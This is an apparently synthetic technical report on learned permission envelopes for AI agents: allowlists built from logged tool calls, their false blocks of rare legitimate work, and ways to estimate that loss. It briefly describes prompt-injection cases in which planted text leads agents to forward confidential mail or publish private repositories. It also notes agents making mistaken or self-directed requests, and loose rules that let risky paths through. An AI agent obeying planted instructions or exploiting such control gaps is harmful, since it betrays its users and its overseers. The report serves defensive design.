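# Learned Permission Envelopes for AI Agents and the Rare Legitimate Requests They Block

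## What a learned permission envelope is and which requests fall outside it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, an email account or a database. Its permission envelope is the set of actions it may take without further approval. A person can write this set down in advance, or a program can record what the agent does in normal use over some weeks or months (the observation window) and then allow only those actions. An envelope built from such a record is a learned permission envelope.

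With a learned envelope, nobody has to foresee every permission the agent will need, and it is harder for a hijacked agent to do things it has never done before. But because the envelope is learned from recorded activity, it also blocks legitimate tasks that are too rare to come up during the recording. For example, if a company learns its finance agent's permissions in spring, the agent may be unable to close the year's books in January.

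### How an agent acts, and where a check fits

A language model only produces output; it cannot send a payment or delete a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer describes to the model which tools exist and what inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured message with the tool's name and arguments, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. The surrounding application runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

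A request is a single tool call with its arguments. A permission check belongs between the request and its execution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this moment as the basic unit of authorization, for low-risk reads as well as consequential writes. Developers can't always add a check there, because some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's code receives any trace of it.

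### Default blocking and least privilege

A learned envelope is a kind of allowlist, meaning a list of what the agent may do, with everything else blocked by default. Administrators have long used allowlists to control which programs run on office computers. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes tools that "permit known good activity and block all other". Antivirus software instead uses a blocklist, which stops known bad activity and permits the rest, so malware that isn't on the list gets through. An allowlist fails in the opposite way, by blocking harmless programs that aren't on it.

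The NIST guide also describes a graylist, which holds items not yet classified as benign or malicious. A user or an administrator might then decide about them. A strict allowlist has no such category and treats unknown items the same as known malicious ones. A system's fallback is whatever it does with a request outside the envelope, from refusing it outright to asking a person.

Default blocking serves an old principle of computer security, least privilege: give each program or person only the authority that the job needs. Organisations rarely achieve this in practice. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis that found accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Organisations settled for giving human staff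 permissions by role because, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task.

Permissions are harder to set in advance for an agent than for a phone app. The app's developer knows what it is for and can list its permissions, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether it needs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a general-purpose agent has neither a fixed purpose nor a fixed program. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy is different, and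 nobody could have written either policy before knowing the request.

Knowing the task is still not enough to determine which permissions an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when somebody grants it authority, since the agent may find out which file or tool it needs only after looking at intermediate results.

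People who write permission rules by hand tend to write broad ones. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that holds an ordinary GitHub access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, so a permission set that covers every task allows more than nearly all of them need.

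A small experiment in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) shows how a fixed rule can be too strict or too loose. An agent attempted 20 file and email tasks. Under a rule that forbade every change to files or mail, it completed none. Under a rule that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, compared with 14.0 with no rule, but it also forwarded confidential emails when a planted message told it to. A careful administrator would write better rules than these blunt baselines, but would still have to guess. As *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, anyone who writes a standing rule has to decide how a preference should apply to cases that have not happened yet.

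### What it means to learn the envelope

A learned permission envelope is based on a record of the agent's requests rather than a guess. The system logs requests during the observation window and sorts them into request types, which are groups of requests that the rules treat as the same, such as reading any file in one folder. It then allows the types it found and blocks the rest. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for agents.

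Other authors use the word "envelope" for limits that people choose. In the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, the owner sets the envelope by hand, and the agent can borrow authority up to that limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that satisfy every condition in a group of agreed contracts; the agent acts freely inside it, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside. A learned envelope is instead inferred from past use, so it can stand in for the owner's decision only to the extent that past use is a good guide to what the owner would have permitted.

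In an invented example, a company runs a finance agent for 90 days and logs 10,000 requests of 400 types. Most requests are routine, such as matching invoices to orders, looking up suppliers and posting payments. But 150 types appear only once, 60 appear twice and 35 appear three times. The other 155 types account for 9,625 requests. The agent's rare legitimate work includes the year-end close, a supplier refund in a foreign currency and a recovery from backup. A typical task needs 8 requests, so blocking one can hold up the other seven.

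### Permissions from the task, and refusal by the model

Several systems derive permissions from the task at hand instead of from the record. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca, a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and other trusted context, and ordinary code checks every action against it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to approve any that are missing. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model draw up a minimal sequence of function calls and a checklist of their parameters from the user's query, and then checks any departure from that plan.

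A task-derived policy can cover rare work such as the year-end close the first time anyone asks for it, because the policy is based on the request itself, whereas a learned envelope has no earlier example to learn from. However, task-derived permissions depend on a model reading the task correctly. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that their policy writer, which sees only trusted information, cannot predict what the agent will need when the user tells it to do whatever the manager's email asks. A learned envelope doesn't require a model to interpret the task at run time, and people can inspect its rules before they take effect. An organisation can also use both, with the learned envelope as an outer limit and a narrower policy for each task inside it, but the envelope will still block a rare legitimate request that the task-derived policy would have allowed.

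An envelope blocks a request after the model has made it, whereas a model that refuses never makes the request. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. If a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails. Rules in ordinary code outside the model produce the same result for a given request every time, whatever text has reached the model.

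That consistency is a drawback when a request is legitimate. Fixed rules check only the form of a request, so they block a year-end close as reliably as a theft. A model can consider the reason for the request, so it need not refuse the close.

### The two errors and their names

A false block stops a legitimate request. A false allow lets a harmful or unauthorised one through. Coverage is the share of future legitimate requests that the envelope allows:

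$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(\text{allowed} \mid \text{legitimate}) = 1 - \text{false-block rate}.$$

That definition specifies future requests because an envelope that allows every type in its log covers the log completely by construction, so its coverage of the log can't show how well it will cover next month's requests. Coverage also doesn't measure safety, since an envelope that allows everything has a coverage of 1.

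The literature has several names for each error. Abaev and colleagues take theirs from the evaluation of access control systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. That account uses terms from detection, where a "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks.

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
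|---|---|---|
| False block | A legitimate request that the system stops | False rejection (Abaev and colleagues); false positive (Anthropic); under-permissioning (Tsai and Bagdasarian) |
| False allow | A harmful or unauthorised request that the system lets through | False acceptance (Abaev and colleagues); false negative (Anthropic); over-permissioning (Tsai and Bagdasarian) |
| Coverage | The share of future legitimate requests that the envelope allows | One minus the false rejection rate or false positive rate |

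Rates under these names are not always comparable. Abaev and colleagues divide false rejections by the number of benign test samples, each a whole run of the application with many tool calls. Anthropic divides by the number of individual tool calls. The same envelope would have a higher rate by the first measure, because a run has many chances to be blocked.

### Four kinds of request outside the envelope

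Some requests outside the envelope are rare and legitimate. They are part of the organisation's established work but happen too rarely to appear in the window, as with the finance agent's recovery from backup. A long enough window would include them.

Other requests are legitimate but new because the work has changed. For example, the company might take on its first Swiss supplier or move its invoices to another folder. These requests don't appear in any past data, so extending the window does not help.

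A mistaken request is one that nobody wanted and no attacker caused. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. Abaev and colleagues saw agents ask for nonexistent files whose names the underlying model had made up. Many stray requests are more routine. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, treats denials as a normal part of operation, since agents try out options and users sometimes have not yet granted the necessary permission.

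Hostile requests serve the purpose of someone other than the user. They usually come from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output and the agent follows them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Requests that a model made in pursuit of its own goal would also count as hostile.

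A log of past requests cannot distinguish legitimate new kinds of request from mistaken or hostile ones. Suppose the finance agent asks to send 18,400 Swiss francs to an account that appears nowhere in its 90 days of records. This could be the foreign-currency refund that comes up every other year or the first payment to the new Swiss supplier. The agent could also have misread the currency on a domestic invoice, or taken the account number from hidden text in a PDF. In all four cases, the request has the same tool, amount, currency and account, and the log contains no earlier request like it. Any rule that depends only on the log and the form of the request must therefore give all four the same answer.

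In Tsai and Bagdasarian's experiment, a planted message asked the agent to forward all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Forwarding them was appropriate when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, but not when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Christodorescu and colleagues make the more general point that an agent that changes course because of something it has read may be doing its job well or obeying an attacker, depending on where the new instruction came from and how far the change reaches.

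Adding more to the log helps up to a point. A version of Anthropic's classifier that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic also shows the classifier the user's messages. Even so, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up. Tool outputs would often show which, but Anthropic withholds them because they can also contain an attacker's text.

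A learned envelope also has a timing problem, because the user's instruction and the origin of the account number do not exist until the payment request, after the learning has finished. Even a more detailed record of the previous 90 days would not contain them.

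## How an envelope is learned from logs and where rare requests are lost

Abaev and colleagues built AgentGuardian, a system that turns a record of an agent's work into rules that ordinary code can enforce. They published one of the resulting policies in full, so readers can work out which line would stop a particular request.

### From recorded runs to rules

Learning begins with a staging phase, in which users work with the agent as usual while a monitoring tool records the language model's prompts, intermediate reasoning and outputs. Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misleads the agent during this phase, so they treat everything recorded as legitimate. The operator can still remove rare or abnormal inputs by setting a minimum-frequency threshold or having IT staff review them.

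AgentGuardian then builds a graph of tool sequences, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. In the published example, a research agent lists the files in a directory, reads one or more of them, searches the web and then creates a directory. During enforcement, the system checks all the calls that led up to the current one. The agent therefore can't read a file before it has listed a directory, even if the user gave it the exact path.

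Inputs need a different treatment, because a list of every file name in the log would not cover new files. The system converts each recorded call into a vector of 150 numbers. Of these, 64 encode the tool's input, 32 the model's reasoning, 32 the result and 16 the type of tool. The other six are numeric attributes such as the time of day and the length of the text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A clustering algorithm groups calls whose vectors are close together and can merge small groups into larger ones. For a travel agent, "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" might start as three clusters and merge into one cluster of American cities.

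Each cluster then yields a rule. For text inputs, the program drafts patterns from shared beginnings and endings, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reduces the drafts to a small set that still covers the legitimate inputs. For numeric attributes, the rule takes the range of values in the cluster. The complete rule for one tool, with $K$ clusters, is

$$\text{allow} = \text{permitted sequence} \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{k=1}^{K} \left(\text{text pattern}_k \wedge \text{numeric ranges}_k\right),$$

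where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\bigvee$ means "at least one of". A call must follow a permitted sequence, and it must also match both the text pattern and the numeric ranges of a single cluster. It can't combine the file name of one cluster with the working hours of another.

Each agent has its own rules for each tool. When a call breaks them, AgentGuardian raises an alert and reports the violation to the agent's model, which interrupts the run. In critical cases, such as the deletion of personal files, AgentGuardian can shut the agent down.

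### What the example policy would stop

The published policy governs the research agent's file-reading tool. In their test, Abaev and colleagues let most numeric attributes reach up to twice the learned limit but enforced the hours strictly. The requests in the right-hand column are invented.

| Condition | Learned from the log | A legitimate request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier calls | A directory listing, then any number of file reads | Reading a file whose path the user supplied, with no listing first |
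| Time of day | 07:33:09 to 20:25:33 | Reading the same file as usual at 21:00 |
| Input length | Up to 9,318 tokens | A call with 20,000 tokens of input |
| Time since the run began | Up to 9.8 seconds | The last file in a long batch, 30 seconds into the run |
| File path | Text files without spaces in their paths | `./AI/annual report.txt` |

The limit on hours reflects when people happened to use the agent during staging, not a judgment that reading files at nine in the evening is dangerous.

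The file pattern allows more than Abaev and colleagues describe. They say it restricts the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI, with further limits on file names in the AI folder. But the last alternative in the pattern accepts any path that begins with `./`, contains no spaces and ends in `.txt`. It therefore allows `./Finance/close.txt`, which is in another folder, and `./../../payroll.txt`, which is outside the working directory. The pattern also rejects `./AI/ai-survey-2025.pdf` because of its extension, so the same line of the policy blocks some harmless requests and allows some risky ones. A reviewer could easily miss this because the two specific alternatives come first.

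### How many benign runs the rules blocked

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications. One researches a topic, reads local files and emails a summary, and the other diagnoses computer faults and can run commands. For each application, they generated 100 benign samples by varying the inputs within valid ranges, then used 60 to learn the rules and 40 to test them. They also added 10 misleading samples that the rules should stop.

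The rules blocked 5 of 40 benign samples in the research application and 3 of 40 in the IT application, or 10% overall. They caught all 10 violations in the research application but missed 2 of 10 in the IT application. These samples are small. If they were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 5% to 19% for the false-block rate and about 3% to 30% for the missed-violation rate.

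Half of the blocked benign samples had unusually long inputs, up to five times the expected length, or took up to ten times as long as expected to process. Abaev and colleagues suggest that these may be anomalies worth stopping anyway. The other half followed a sequence of tools that had not appeared during staging, which they take as a sign that the learning set was too small. Text patterns caused none of these blocks.

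Another six benign runs failed because the model made up a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. AgentGuardian flagged all six, and Abaev and colleagues count them separately because flagging them was correct. But the user's request was legitimate each time, and with these runs included, 14 of the 80 benign runs (17.5%) failed. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, failures caused by model errors rose from 4 to 24 in the research application and from 2 to 13 in the IT application.

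The 10% figure probably understates how often such rules would block rare work. The test samples came from the same process as the learning samples, which was meant to represent typical use, and they include nothing like a year-end close. The published examples of misleading samples are also fairly easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs or a complaint about a slow computer that ends with a command to list all the users on the network.

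Abaev and colleagues call automatic policy generation the main bottleneck of their approach and write that "rare but valid inputs may fall outside the learned distribution". They don't recommend simply making the rules broader, because they say aggressive generalisation would weaken the policy.

### Where rare requests drop out

An observation window of only 60 runs can easily miss a rare task. If 1% of runs involve a certain kind of task, and runs are independent, the chance that none of the 60 involves it is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. Even a large number of runs may not include seasonal work such as the finance agent's year-end close.

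A minimum-frequency filter removes some of the rare requests that did appear in the log. Suppose the company in the finance example keeps only request types that appear at least three times. It then discards the 150 types that appeared once and the 60 that appeared twice, which make up more than half of the 400 types but only 270 of the 10,000 requests. The envelope would block 2.7% of the requests in the log the company used to learn it.

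Such a filter is meant to remove mistakes and attacks, which are also likely to be rare in the log. But a count can't show whether a request that occurred once was a legitimate recovery from backup or the result of a misread invoice. The filter also keeps errors that the agent makes repeatedly. Abaev and colleagues found that the planning errors of smaller models got into the recorded runs and made the resulting policies worse. Having a person review the 210 rare types would be slower but feasible, and the reviewer could ask the finance department what each one was for.

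Narrow rules can fail to match requests that closely resemble recorded ones. OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, gives the example of a rule for commands that begin with `gh pr view`, which display a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule matches `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes between `pr` and `view`. If an agent used only the first form during the observation window, its first command in the second form could fall outside the rule.

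The last loss comes from requiring several conditions at once. Take the five numeric conditions in AgentGuardian's example policy: the hours, the input length, the output length, the idle time and the time since the run began. Suppose the range for each comes from 60 independent values, and the work doesn't change at all. The next value is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/61. The hours have both a lower and an upper limit, so they fail with probability 2/61. The probability that the next request fails at least one condition is then

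$$\frac{2}{61} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one failure}) \;\le\; \frac{2+1+1+1+1}{61} = \frac{6}{61},$$

or between 3% and 10%, depending on how often the failures coincide. This is before the text pattern and the tool sequence come into play. Letting values exceed their limits by a factor of two, as Abaev and colleagues did, should prevent many of these failures, though not the ones that concern the hours.

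Rare work tends to fail several conditions at once. A year-end close may run into the evening, involve longer documents than usual and require the agent to call tools in an unfamiliar order. If an administrator widened the permitted hours after the first block, the limit on document length would then block the task.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measures how adding one condition affects the share of benign tasks blocked. Its rules come from a plan for each task rather than from logs, but they are combined in the same way. With a check on the scope of each tool call, the system blocked 16.2% of benign tasks. Adding a required order of calls raised this to 31.1%, while the attack success rate fell by only 2.2 percentage points. In the development tasks, 26 of the 35 benign calls that the system flagged had failed an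 ordering condition. Agents can often do the same job in more than one order, so ordering rules are especially likely to block harmless work.

### Why a log gives only a lower bound

Organisations were deriving access rules from logs, a technique called policy mining, well before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. The central difficulty, as Xu and Stoller (2018) explain in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, is that a log shows which permissions people used, but people may hold many others they had no occasion to use. A nurse who didn't open a certain patient's file last month may well have been entitled to. The log therefore gives a lower bound on what people are allowed to do, and a policy that grants only the logged permissions will be too strict. Cloud providers face the same problem when they recommend removing permissions that nobody has used for some time.

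The lower bound holds only if every logged request was legitimate. Xu and Stoller allow for logs that contain misuse or error, so their mined policy may depart from the log in both directions. They call a permission that the policy grants but the log lacks an over-assignment. An under-assignment is a permission that appears in the log but that the policy leaves out. Their algorithm looks for rules that keep the following sum small:

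$$Q = \text{size of the rules} + w_o\,\frac{\text{number of over-assignments}}{\text{number of users}} + w_u \!\!\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{under-assignments}}\!\! \text{freq}(p).$$

A policy's size is a weighted count of the elements in its rules, so shorter policies score better. The frequency of a permission, $\text{freq}(p)$, is its share of all log entries. Whoever runs the algorithm chooses the weights $w_o$ and $w_u$.

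Weighting by frequency makes rare permissions more likely to be left out. Suppose the finance agent used its refund permission once in 10,000 requests, and that a separate rule for refunds would add 3 to the size. Leaving the permission out adds only $0.0001\,w_u$ to the sum, so the rule is worth including only if $w_u$ is above 30,000. For a permission used in 2,000 of the requests, a rule of the same size is worth including once $w_u$ is above 15. Raising $w_u$ enough to allow the refund would also allow every mistake the agent made once.

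The over-assignment term counts every unlogged permission equally, so permission to read a public price list adds as much to the sum as permission to change a supplier's bank details. An organisation that mines rules for an agent could instead weight unlogged permissions by the harm they could do, so that the rules allow reading more readily than payments.

Policy mining can nevertheless recover permissions that nobody used. Xu and Stoller's algorithm starts from a logged permission and tries to replace specific values with a relationship between the user and the resource. One rule in their project-management case study lets people read the non-proprietary tasks of their own projects if they have the required expertise. The rule covers tasks they have never opened because it refers to the project and the expertise, not the task's name. For the finance agent, a comparable rule might allow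 payment to any approved supplier up to the amount of an open invoice. It would cover the first payment to the new Swiss supplier if somebody had approved that supplier, but not the foreign-currency refund, which has no open invoice.

Rules of this kind need information from outside the log, such as a list of approved suppliers. Xu and Stoller tested their method on small hand-written case studies and synthetic policies, and report it was effective even when the log reflected only a fraction of the permissions. Logs from real organisations are a harder test, and Sanders and Yue later used cloud audit logs to measure how often mined policies granted too much or too little.

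### How far a rule should reach

Every learned rule must cover more than the exact requests in the log, and its breadth is how much more it covers. Administrators of office computers face a similar choice about breadth when they approve either a single program or everything a software publisher has signed, as Figma's engineers did when they introduced an allowlist.

AgentGuardian's text patterns became narrower when they were learned from more samples, whereas a simple list of allowed requests could only become broader, since each new request could only add an entry. When Abaev and colleagues learned the rules for its file-writing tool from 10 samples, the pattern accepted practically any text. With 60 samples, the patterns were much more restrictive. A likely explanation is that 10 varied inputs have too little in common for the program to find a useful pattern, so it falls back on one that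 matches everything, while with 60 it can find groups of similar inputs and write a pattern for each.

A short observation window can therefore make the same policy both too loose and too strict. Its text patterns may allow almost anything, while its permitted hours and tool sequences may exclude ordinary work, since these only widen as data comes in. Abaev and colleagues wanted to learn policies from smaller subsets and test them on the remaining inputs, but gave up because the patterns learned from 10 samples matched every input. So their results don't show how the false-block rate changes as the record grows.

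Broad patterns may also explain why no text pattern caused a false block in the main test. If the other patterns are like the one for reading files, they would rarely block anything. The IT application accepts complaints in free text, and Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that no regular expression can reliably distinguish harmless instructions from hostile ones in such text. A pattern that allows any complaint also allows one that ends with a malicious command.

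Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how broad handwritten rules can become. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Users can choose not to be asked again, which, according to Anthropic, permanently allows the command in that project directory. They can also write allow rules in a settings file, and these rules may contain wildcards.

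Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright, and that another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives. A Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so a rule that allows any Python command practically allows anything the user can do. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

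It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half have a rule that permits nearly everything, and hardly anyone who wrote shell rules by hand has kept to narrow ones. If they are shares of users with a rule, about a quarter of all active users have such a broad rule. In both cases, many users have an allowlist that restricts very little. Presumably most of them added the broad rule to stop a stream of prompts about harmless scripts. `Bash(python:*)` does this in one line, whereas allowing each script separately requires another rule whenever the agent writes a new script.

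Anthropic responded by restricting such rules in auto mode, where a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. In this mode, Claude Code disables any allow rule that would let arbitrary code bypass the classifier. According to Anthropic, this includes rules that allow blanket shell access, wildcards for interpreters and the run commands of package managers, though the company concedes that any such list will be incomplete. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force.

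Even a narrow rule can allow more than its author intended. Anthropic warns that a command with an approved beginning may continue with a destructive option or point to a script the author never considered. Users who worry about this can send every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait each time. Because a prefix rule checks only how a command begins, it can allow a dangerous ending and still block a harmless command with its words in a different order. Changing the prefix's length reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Correcting both requires a rule that accounts for what the command does.

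### Coding agents that propose rules from past sessions

Some coding agents learn allow rules from their own logs. Anthropic's *Commands* lists the Claude Code command `/fewer-permission-prompts`, which scans past session transcripts for common read-only calls and adds an allowlist to the project's settings. It covers shell commands and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services.

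Masaoka (2026), a developer, reports in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* that the command reads up to 50 of the most recent sessions from all projects, keeps read-only calls that appear at least three times, and presents at most the 20 most frequent. In Masaoka's trial, it examined 565 shell commands and 52 MCP calls and added four rules, all for tools that look up documentation. It left out frequent commands such as `grep` and `ls` because Claude Code already runs them without asking. It also left out `python3`, which can run arbitrary code, and commands such as `mkdir` and `rm`, which change files.

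This command applies a limited window and a minimum frequency, like the finance agent's envelope, and then adds a judgement about harm. The harm filter keeps frequent but risky actions from becoming standing permissions, which is the most obvious danger of learning from a log. *Claude Permissions Optimizer*, a third-party tool from skills.sh, works similarly. It uses session history to find safe commands and leaves destructive ones for the user to add by hand. But the harm filter also keeps some legitimate work off the allowlist, however often it recurs. With such a tool, the finance agent could learn to look up suppliers without asking, but it would never learn to pay them without asking.

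Missing a rare command matters less for a coding agent with a person at the keyboard than it would for AgentGuardian. The agent asks the person about a command outside the list instead of refusing it, so a missed command usually means one more question. An organisation that used the same conservative filters for an unattended agent, and had it refuse every command outside the list, would block a great deal of ordinary work.

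Claude Code has a second command, `/auto-mode-setup`. According to Anthropic, it reads the hosts, storage locations and command names in a project's recent sessions, along with the project's configuration files. It then drafts a plain-language description of the systems the organisation trusts, and sometimes rules as well. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it afterwards. The classifier consults the description when judging a new action. A description such as "our deployment servers are internal" can apply to a command that nobody has run before, so it may handle rare requests better than a list of commands, though it leaves more to the classifier's interpretation.

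Codex may propose a rule after a single request to run a command outside its sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access). The rule applies to commands that begin the same way, and OpenAI advises users to check the proposed prefix carefully before accepting it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise prefixes, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust program's tests. Because Codex can propose a rule at the first request, a rare command doesn't have to reach a minimum count, but the user has to choose the rule's breadth from one example, in the middle of other work.

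### Borrowing decisions from other users

A request that is rare for one user may be common across many. One company's finance agent closes the books once a year, but a log pooled from a thousand companies would contain plenty of year-end closes. Recommendation systems use this idea to suggest films through collaborative filtering, which finds people with similar tastes and predicts that someone will like what those people liked.

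Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to permissions in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants saw situations in which the assistant would pass personal data to a tool, such as passport details to a travel-booking service. They could tell it to always share the data, never share it, share it this time and ask again, or withhold it this time and ask again. The questions covered eight areas of life, including health, finance and shopping.

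Collaborative filtering, one of the prediction system's two parts, arranges the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each request. Most of the table is empty. The method represents each person and each request as a vector, and adjusts the vectors so that people who gave similar answers have similar vectors. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies the person's vector by the request's vector and predicts "allow" if the result exceeds a threshold.

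The second part is a language model that predicts a person's next decision from their earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. In the combined system, it also receives predictions from collaborative filtering, but only confident ones, which cover 35% of the requests. Including the rest made the system less accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, using only questions it had not seen that person answer. The system could err by sharing data that the person wanted to withhold (a wrong grant) or by withholding data that the person would have shared (a wrong denial, the equivalent of a false block).

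| Method | Accuracy | Wrong grants | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering alone | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Language model alone | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Both together | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

In this experiment, adding similar users' decisions to the language model produced a small gain, almost entirely because it wrongly granted fewer requests. This made the system somewhat safer, but the rate at which it denied legitimate requests was practically unchanged.

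People allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always predicted "allow" would be right 69% of the time. Without any history for a person, the system was right 66.9% of the time, so demographic details alone seem to have helped little. Accuracy rose to 77.7% when the system had a person's earlier decisions on just one to four queries.

The system was more accurate when it could decline to answer. It reached 94.4% accuracy on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, but this leaves the person to decide the other 74.1%. The test was also easier than real use in one respect. Wu and colleagues scored only firm answers ("always" or "never"), and participants gave firm answers to fewer than half of the requests for data that the task needed.

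Wrong denials were concentrated on sensitive data. The system wrongly withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where the person would have shared them, and driving-licence numbers in 66.7%. Participants also disagreed most about these items, so the choices of similar users are a weaker guide. Such errors would stop an agent that books travel or pays bills when it needs the data.

Collaborative filtering by itself can't make predictions for a type of data that nobody has encountered, because the table has no column for it. In the combined system, only the language model can handle such a request. Pooling the logs of many companies would therefore help with a year-end close, which happens at every company, but not with a refund procedure that only one company uses.

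Another user's permission is also weaker evidence than one's own. When Wu and colleagues showed participants requests for data that the task didn't need, 97% of participants agreed to share some of it at least once. A system trained on such answers learns what people tend to permit, including requests they would have been wiser to refuse. The problem could be worse between companies. One firm may let its agent issue refunds while another requires two signatures, and the first firm's log wouldn't show the second firm's rule.

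## Estimating how much legitimate work will be blocked

A company can estimate how much legitimate work a learned envelope will block before enforcing it. The simplest method is a single division using figures from the log the envelope was learned from. It works well for rare requests that arrive at random, but it doesn't account for requests tied to particular dates, such as those for a year-end close, so the company also needs to test its rules on later logs.

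### Counting the request types that appear once

An envelope that allows every request type in the log blocks a legitimate request only if its type is not in the log. The missing mass is the probability that the next legitimate request has such a new type. As *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) points out, estimating the missing mass by checking the log against itself always gives 0.

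Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains a better estimate as a test that leaves out one request at a time. Take one request out of the finance agent's log, learn the envelope from the other 9,999, and see whether it allows the request you removed. Then put that request back and repeat the test with the next one, until you have tried all 10,000. The envelope blocks a removed request only if no other request in the log has the same type, which means that the type appeared exactly once. The log has 150 such types, so

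$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{\text{types seen once}}{\text{number of requests}} = \frac{150}{10{,}000} = 1.5\%.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire repeat I. J. Good's account of its origin. During the Second World War, the German navy's Enigma operators picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order. The operators tended to open the book at the same places, such as at a crease in the binding, so some sequences came up more often. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the codebreakers had already seen the current sequence. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

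The estimate works because its expected value is close to the expected missing mass. If type $j$ has probability $p_j$, it is absent from a log of $n$ independent requests with probability $(1-p_j)^n$, so the expected missing mass is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n$. The expected number of types seen once, divided by $n$, is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. The exponents differ by one, and McAllester and Schapire prove that the sums differ by at most $1/n$, which is 0.01 percentage points for the finance agent.

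Chance also affects how many types appear once. With $K_1$ types seen once and $K_2$ seen twice, the standard error for independent requests is roughly $\sqrt{K_1 + 2K_2}/n$. Here it is $\sqrt{270}/10{,}000$, or 0.16 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 1.2% to 1.8%. McAllester and Schapire also derive a guarantee that holds for any distribution of types, but it is much looser and would put the finance agent's missing mass below 10.7% with 95% confidence.

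The estimate is most reliable when there are many rare types. If each type is instead half as common as the one before, then on average only one or two types appear exactly once, however long the log is, and the estimate can easily be several times too high or too low. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* proves that no estimator avoids such relative errors for every distribution. The errors are tiny in absolute terms, so they matter little to a company that only wants to know whether it will block 1% of requests or 5%. But even when no type appears exactly once in the log, some types may still be missing from it.

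The estimate also depends on how the company sorts requests into types. If every invoice number created a new type, nearly every request would be new and the estimate would be close to 100%. Rules made of patterns and numeric ranges, like AgentGuardian's, may have no list of types to count. In that case, the company can still leave out part of the log, relearn the rules from the rest, and see which of the omitted requests they block.

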